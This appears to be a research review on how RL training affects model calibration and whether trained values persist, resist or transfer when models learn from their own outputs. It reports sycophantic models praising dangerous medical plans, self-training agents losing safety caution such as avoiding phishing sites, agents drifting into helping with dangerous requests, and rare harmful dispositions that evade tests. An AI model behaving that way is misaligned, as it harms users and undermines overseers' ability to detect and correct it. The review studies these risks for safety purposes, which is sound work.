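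Damage to calibration isn't inevitable. In the running example, any mixture of A and B would earn the full reward, so a policy can get the highest possible reward without putting all its probability on a single output. Ma and colleagues claim that every highest-reward policy does put all its probability on one output, and they call overconfidence a structural consequence of RLVR, but their proof shows only that one such policy exists. Narrowing onto a right answer also doesn't harm calibration, because confidence and accuracy rise together.

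The evidence suggests that low entropy mostly accompanies overconfidence in stated confidence rather than causing it. The models in all four studies were already badly overconfident before RLVR, and Wang and colleagues found that RLCR lowered ECE while the entropy of the confidence tokens stayed low. A model that always answers X, always states 60% and is right 60% of the time would have zero entropy and perfect calibration. A better explanation for why stated confidence stays too high is that the reward does not depend on it. Low entropy then makes the error harder to correct, because the model rarely tries a lower number.

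How often a model uses doubt words is a separate measure from its entropy. GRPO usually lowers entropy, yet it made doubt words more common in two of the three settings that Kim and colleagues tested. Self-distillation on science questions can produce a model that uses fewer doubt words than one trained with GRPO but has higher token entropy. These measurements of entropy and doubt come from different experiments, so they don't establish how the two are related. Still, they give developers little reason to assume that a model with a healthy entropy curve still voices its doubts.

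## Do a model's trained values hold when it learns from its own outputs?

Developers train models to admit ignorance, refuse dangerous requests and disagree with users who are wrong. If these behaviours count as a model's values, those values depend on which outputs the model is likely to produce. Training a model on its own outputs could therefore weaken a value, just as it makes rare words rarer, or strengthen it, just as it makes the most common answer more common.

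A value can be stable in three ways. It *persists* if it keeps its strength while a model, or a succession of models, learns from its own outputs. It *resists* later training if new data or rewards that favour something else don't change it. It *transfers* if it still shapes behaviour in situations unlike those in training. Suppose a model has learned to say when it can't find a source instead of inventing one. It might keep this habit through twenty rounds of training on its own answers, but lose it after training on fifty outside examples with invented sources. The habit might also never have appeared in a language missing from the model's original training data.

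### Seven traits over many rounds

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test of whether trained traits persist in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further.) They studied seven traits: sycophancy (flattering agreement), hopelessness, misanthropy, misalignment (harmful advice), superstitious optimism about luck, a mystical tone they call "bliss", and pessimism about Nvidia's shares. They fine-tuned an initial model on a few examples of one trait to produce a *seeded* model. Each model, starting with the seeded one, then generated text from new prompts to train the next.

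Another model, GPT-4o-mini, scored each answer from 1 to 100 for the strength of the trait and for coherence, using 12 questions per trait. If $s(M_j)$ is the trait score after round *j*, a run counts as amplification when

$$\max_{j \ge 4}\,\big[s(M_j) - s(M_{\text{seed}})\big] \ge 15$$

The researchers chose a 15-point threshold to stay above the noise in their scores. Under this rule, a temporary peak counts as amplification, and a trait that starts above 85 can't count as amplified.

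In the main supervised tests, every round restarted from the initial model, so a trait could pass between rounds only through the generated text. Traits mostly stayed level or decayed. With enough seed examples, the bliss trait lasted at least 20 rounds without growing, and it was most stable when each round used 250 or 1,000 generated answers.

The exceptions were sensitive to small changes in the setup. Optimism about luck grew stronger when the seed set had 24 examples and each round used 30 or 40 generated answers. With 26 seed examples, it fell almost to zero by the sixth round. Larger samples gave steadier scores, which suggests that many of the rises and falls came from sampling error, which also makes rare words disappear. A set of 30 answers can easily show a trait unusually strongly or weakly by chance.

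Roe and colleagues then repeated the amplifying runs with new random seeds. When they reused the original seeded model, 43 of 170 repeats amplified the trait, and 36 of those 43 involved hopelessness. When they also retrained the seeded model, only one of 170 did. The second result makes amplification look more fragile than it is, because many of the retrained models never acquired the trait. A small change in training could be enough to prevent that. For hopelessness, increasing the seed examples from 14 to 16 raised the score from about 5% to 40%, and two more examples took it past 80%.

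The researchers also trained models on free-form documents, which resemble the web text used in pretraining more closely than chat answers do. They tested bliss, misalignment and pessimism about Nvidia on four models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Amplification occurred in 12 of 270 trials. In the clearest cases, it occurred with 30 documents per round and disappeared with 50. Because the researchers chose which settings to try, this proportion doesn't show how likely amplification is in a commercial training run.

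When supervised training amplified a trait, it usually also made the model's writing worse. The optimistic model ended up writing little except lucky emojis, and hopeless models repeated apologies. Roe and colleagues see this as a natural protection, since a broken model is easy to notice. But some of the sycophantic models still wrote fluently while praising plans to stop taking medication or to replace surgery with essential oils.

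These experiments provide less evidence about whether traits transfer to different kinds of prompts, because most of the test questions asked for everyday advice, as the training prompts did. The misalignment trait is a partial exception. Its seed examples contained risky financial advice, while the test questions covered subjects such as a lost wallet or a dispute over a parking space.

### When preference training strengthens a trait

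The results changed with DPO. The preferred answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the initial model. This setup imitates users who always like the newest version better, although no person judged the pairs. Each round continued from the previous model instead of starting again.

| Training material | Each round starts from | Change in the trait |
|---|---|---|
| Chat answers, supervised | Initial model | Mostly level or falling, with isolated rises |
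| Documents, supervised | Initial model | 12 rises in 270 trials |
| Documents, supervised | Previous model | No clear rise |
| Preference pairs, DPO | Previous model | Large rises in luck and bliss, moderate in misanthropy, very small in misalignment |
| Preference pairs, DPO | Initial model | Mostly level |

Roe and colleagues conclude that amplification most likely comes from continual training after pretraining. Their results support a narrower conclusion, because continuing to train the previous model didn't cause amplification in the document experiment. In DPO, the preference pairs also push the model away from the initial model's answers, and this push builds up when each round starts from the previous round's model.

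A simple calculation shows how. Let $g_j$ be the logarithm of the odds that an answer shows the trait after round *j*, minus the same quantity for the initial model. Suppose each round of DPO adds a fraction *c* of the difference between the two models that wrote the pairs. Then

$$g_j^{\text{continue}} = (1+c)\,g_{j-1}, \qquad g_j^{\text{restart}} = c\,g_{j-1}$$

If the trait appears in 10% of the initial model's answers and 20% of the seeded model's, and *c* is 0.5, three rounds of continued training raise its share to 63%, while three rounds with restarts lower it to 11%.

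The calculation also suggests that restarting protects a model only if each round of training is weak. Training to the exact optimum of the DPO loss would make *c* equal to 1/β, where β is the weight on the reference model. Roe and colleagues used β between 0.025 and 0.4, which would put *c* between 2.5 and 40, so even restarted models would amplify the trait. Their runs probably stopped well short of the optimum, since each round made one pass over a small number of pairs. This is a deduction from the loss function, but it fits one of their results. With a constant learning rate and a large set of pairs, restarted models did amplify the trait somewhat, although it stopped growing after the second round.

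In the continued runs, the previous round's model also served as the reference model, so β never held the policy close to the original model. Amplification still occurred when the rejected answers came from the model two rounds back, and over a wide range of settings.

A trait can strengthen without the outputs becoming less varied. Roe and colleagues measured the *branching factor*, the exponential of average token entropy, which is roughly the number of plausible next tokens. In the luck experiment, the branching factor initially rose in every run that amplified the trait, then later fell sharply in the three runs where coherence broke down. This measure doesn't distinguish more varied advice from more varied wording, and sentences became much shorter as the traits grew. But a developer who tracked only entropy would have had no warning that the model was changing.

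*Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* offers a theory of such loops based on iterated learning, the research on language change that Guo and colleagues drew on. According to Roe and colleagues, it proves that a model's existing biases will amplify under repeated training, and it confirms this in a DPO experiment on answer length. But most of the traits that Roe and colleagues implanted did not grow in their own supervised experiments, which limits how widely the proof can apply.

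### Political slant in GPT-2

An earlier experiment found that political bias grew under supervised training. In *Bias Amplification*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the small model GPT-2 on 1,518 American news articles, split equally among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. The model then rewrote the articles in blocks of 64 tokens, and the researchers trained the next model on the results, repeating the process for ten generations. They used a separate classifier to measure the political leaning of each article.

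Before any fine-tuning, the classifier rated 46.8% of GPT-2's articles as right-leaning and 47.9% as centrist. Fine-tuning on the balanced human articles raised the right-leaning share to 53.7%. That share then climbed to 67.6% by the sixth generation and levelled off. The centrist share stayed at about 35%, so left-leaning articles almost disappeared.

The slant persisted and grew, but the method of generation may have caused much of the growth. Wang and colleagues used deterministic generation, which always gives the same continuation for the same prompt. Like beam search in the OPT-125M experiment, this method can turn a model's slight preference for right-leaning phrases into a training set that leaves out the alternatives. Text quality also declined until much of the output was incoherent, and a classifier trained on professional news may not classify such text reliably.

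Keeping a random 10% of the real articles in every round reduced the right-leaning share to 41.9% by the tenth generation, and accumulating all earlier data reduced it to 42.7%. In another experiment, which started from centrist articles only, keeping 10% of the real articles prevented the decline in quality, but the centrist share still rose from 72.9% to 88.2%. Wang and colleagues conclude that bias can amplify even without model collapse.

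That rise can be explained without a self-reinforcing bias. The real articles in this experiment were all centrist, so each round added more centrist text. If every model exactly reproduced the mix it trained on, the non-centrist share would shrink by a tenth per round, and the centrist share would reach about 91% after ten rounds, which is above the observed 88.2%.

Wang and colleagues also looked inside the model for signs that bias and quality change through separate mechanisms. Of 9,216 neurons, 3,243 had weight changes that correlated with changes in bias, 1,033 had weight changes that correlated with changes in quality, and 389 were in both groups. Two unrelated groups of these sizes would share about 364 neurons. The result is compatible with separate causes, but it doesn't show that any of these neurons produced the bias.

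The conflict with Roe and colleagues is partly a matter of definition. The right-leaning share rose by 13.9 points from the first fine-tuned model to its peak, which would fall just short of a 15-point threshold. One scale counts articles and the other grades the strength of a trait, but the comparison shows that "mostly stable" can include changes that other researchers would call amplification. The experiments also differ in model size, and GPT-2 already had its slant, while Roe and colleagues implanted the traits they studied.

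Neither experiment separates the effect of generated text from the effect of repeated fine-tuning. In *Bias Amplification*, a single round of fine-tuning on balanced human articles increased GPT-2's slant, even without generated text. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026), which studies whether synthetic biographies amplify or reduce social biases, includes a control for this in which a model trains repeatedly on the same human-written data.

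### Feedback through users

A model's outputs can also return to it through the people who read them. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose that models learn beliefs from users, repeat them with added authority, and then learn them again from the users they have influenced. They call the result *lock-in*, in which one set of beliefs becomes dominant and hard to dislodge.

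In their mathematical model, a group of people and one language model estimate an unknown number. Each person makes noisy observations, tells the model their current estimate and receives the combined estimate of the whole group. People treat this as independent evidence, although it already contains their own earlier reports, so they count the same observations repeatedly. If there are *N* − 1 people, the model gives each person's report a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the model's a weight of λ₂, then the group fails to find the truth when

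$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1$$

The left-hand side is the factor by which recycled confidence grows on each trip through the model and back. When this factor is above 1, the confidence grows exponentially while new observations arrive at a steady rate, so early errors eventually outweigh everything people observe later. With 100 people, the factor exceeds 1 whenever both weights exceed 0.1. The theorem doesn't establish how far from the truth the group ends up. The mathematical model also assumes that the language model has no evidence of its own, and people in larger groups may trust the combined opinion less.

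Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with 100 agents played by GPT-4.1-Nano. The agents started with opinions from an online debate forum and repeatedly consulted an "authority" that had access to all their opinions. Their opinions moved towards one end of the scale on all four topics. This shows that the process can occur when agents are told to trust the authority, but the agents were copies of one language model and may not change their minds as people do.

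Qiu and colleagues also analysed WildChat, a set of conversations between about 167,000 people and versions of ChatGPT. They measured the variety of concepts related to morality, politics or religion in the users' messages. Over time, this variety fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. On their main measure, the trend also turned downward when each of three new model versions arrived. Among the most active users, the effect was negative on all six measures of variety, but statistically significant on only two. The researchers call the evidence preliminary and don't know why the drops occurred.

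These tests concern the diversity of users' ideas, so they don't show whether a model's own values persist, resist change or transfer. But they suggest how the preferences in Roe and colleagues' DPO experiment could arise. If users come to like whatever the current model does, and a developer keeps training the same model on their choices, a trait could grow stronger with each round. So far, the evidence covers parts of this loop separately. Roe and colleagues assumed the users' preferences, and Qiu and colleagues didn't observe how the users' messages changed the next model.

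### Agents that keep learning

Some agents, which are models that carry out tasks through software tools, continue to learn from their own experience. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) compared the safety of such systems before and after self-training and found that it declined in every model trained on data it had generated itself. An agent that trained on tasks it had created also became less safe in most categories of a computer-use test. Before this training, it avoided phishing websites, which imitate real ones to steal information, but it lost this caution completely.

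This is compatible with the finding that traits mostly persist or decay without amplifying, because a decline in safety is a form of decay. The results probably differ because the models practised different things. Roe and colleagues' models trained on text that expressed the trait in question. An agent that practises only completing tasks gets few examples of refusing or stopping, so other updates can weaken those habits even if no example discourages them.

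*Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) claims that such decay can reinforce itself after deployment. If an agent gains from breaking a rule, it becomes more likely to break rules again, and the decline could speed up past a certain point. Ordinary forgetting differs because it would not require rule-breaking to be rewarded.

An agent's behaviour can also drift while its parameters stay fixed. *The Devil Behind Moltbook* (2026) describes agents in an online community that first refused dangerous requests and later helped with them, sometimes on the grounds that the discussion was academic. It attributes this change to the growing conversation, which gradually outweighed the agents' original instructions. The value failed to carry over to long interactions, and a new conversation might restore the earlier behaviour. But training a model on those conversations could make the drift part of its parameters.

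### The stage that sets a model's stances

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) studied whether a model's values resist later training. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with three to eight billion parameters and tested them throughout training on 550 questions about topics such as immigration and abortion. For each question, GPT-4o estimated how far the model's answers supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. They averaged these estimates to measure the model's values.

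Supervised fine-tuning set the model's political stances early. When a small Llama model was trained on WildChat conversations, the neutral share of its answers on immigration rose by 38 percentage points and nearly peaked within the first 9% of training. When the same model was trained instead on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions and answers, the supportive share rose by 15 points and the neutral share barely rose. The stances followed the data, since 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca ones were supportive. Neither dataset's creators had meant to teach political views.

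Bhatia and colleagues then applied three kinds of preference training, including DPO and PPO. PPO is an older reinforcement learning method in which the current model generates answers and a learned reward scores them. With two standard preference datasets, one method raised support on climate change by 27 points, but most shifts were much smaller. The paper's summary of little or no change is therefore too strong. The preferred and rejected answers in these datasets differed mainly in style and length and rarely in stance, so training on them did little to favor one set of values over another.

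They therefore created 9,453 pairs of answers, one supporting a position and the other opposing it. When the supportive answer was preferred, DPO increased the small Llama model's support on immigration by 53 points. When the opposing answer was preferred, DPO moved the model only partway toward opposition, which did not become its main stance. PPO changed support by two points or less in either direction.

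They explain the partial shift by arguing that DPO gives a stronger training signal for answers that are already likely. But in the simple case where training can change every logit separately, the first DPO step multiplies the odds by the same factor however rare the preferred answer is. A rare stance then ends up less common because it started out less common. The same factor that raises one stance from 40% to 89% raises another from 5% to only 39%. A partial shift therefore doesn't prove that the original stance resisted the training.

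PPO learns from the model's own samples, so it may have failed to increase opposition because it rarely saw an opposing answer to reward. That can't explain why it also failed to increase support, which was already common. Bhatia and colleagues attribute the lack of change to the penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model, and a weaker penalty allowed larger shifts. They also cite a 2026 analysis of Google's Gemini models, by Engels and colleagues, as evidence that supervised fine-tuning shapes safety behaviour in a similar way.

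### Does narrowing entrench values?

If training on a model's own samples can change only what the model samples, a narrower model should be harder to change. Suppose a model shows some behaviour once in 10,000 answers. The probability that it appears at least once among 64 answers to a question is

$$1 - 0.9999^{64} \approx 0.006$$

or 0.6%. In the other 99.4% of groups, no reward can favour or punish the behaviour directly.

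A behaviour that occurs in one of every 10,000 answers can still appear during training. If 10,000 questions each give it a chance to occur, and the model answers each 64 times, it should appear about 64 times in total. GRPO also responds strongly to a lone exception. If one answer in 64 earns nothing and the others earn 1, that answer's advantage is −√63, or about −7.9. But if narrowing reduces the behaviour to one in a million answers, there is a 53% chance that it never appears in the same training run.

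A behaviour can also be rare because the situation that triggers it is rare. A model might always ignore instructions in a certain kind of emergency, but if no training question describes such an emergency, sampling more answers will not reveal this. More varied sampling would help find unlikely answers to common questions, but finding this behaviour requires new questions that describe the emergency.

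The rarity of bad answers could protect a model's good disposition. Suppose a model almost always refuses to help with fraud, and a faulty reward favours helping. An exact policy-gradient step pushes an answer in proportion to its probability, so if the model starts out helping one time in 10,000, helping would take about a hundred times as long to become common as if it started at one in 100. It would take only about ten times as long with GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group, if the groups are large. Rarity therefore only delays the change, and updates from other questions can alter the refusal in the meantime.

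The same rarity can hide a bad disposition. If a behaviour appears in one of every 10,000 answers, a test with 1,000 answers would miss it about 90% of the time. Training would seldom penalise it either, yet it would appear about a thousand times in ten million conversations. If training on other questions reduced the frequency to one in a million, the model would be safer, but the behaviour would still appear about ten times and would be harder to find.

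Self-training could eliminate caution that is rare. Suppose an agent stops to ask for confirmation in 1% of tasks, the few where a mistake would be serious. If the reward counts only finished tasks, pausing earns no reward, and a filter that keeps only successful attempts removes the pauses from the next training set. The phishing result shows that self-training can remove caution, but that agent seems to have usually been cautious before training, so rarity may not explain the loss. Yang's locked mathematics problems show that training can make rare correct solutions vanish, but it is an inference that the same would happen to rare caution.

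Supervised data can still change all of these behaviours because a developer can supply examples that the model would almost never produce. One supervised example of an answer with probability *p* raises that answer's logit in proportion to 1 − *p*. At a probability of 0.0001, that increase is 0.9999, while the average increase from an exact policy-gradient step is at most 0.0001 if rewards lie between 0 and 1. Preference pairs written by another model can also change rare behaviour, since the model in training doesn't have to generate them.

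Experiments suggest that a small amount of outside training can change a model's values. In *Value Drifts*, models' stances changed within a small fraction of supervised training, and Roe and colleagues made a model hopeless with fewer than 20 examples. Narrowing may therefore protect a value when a model trains on its own samples, but a small set of outside examples could still change it. No experiment has yet tested this protection by giving the same later training to models that share a value but differ in how narrow they are.
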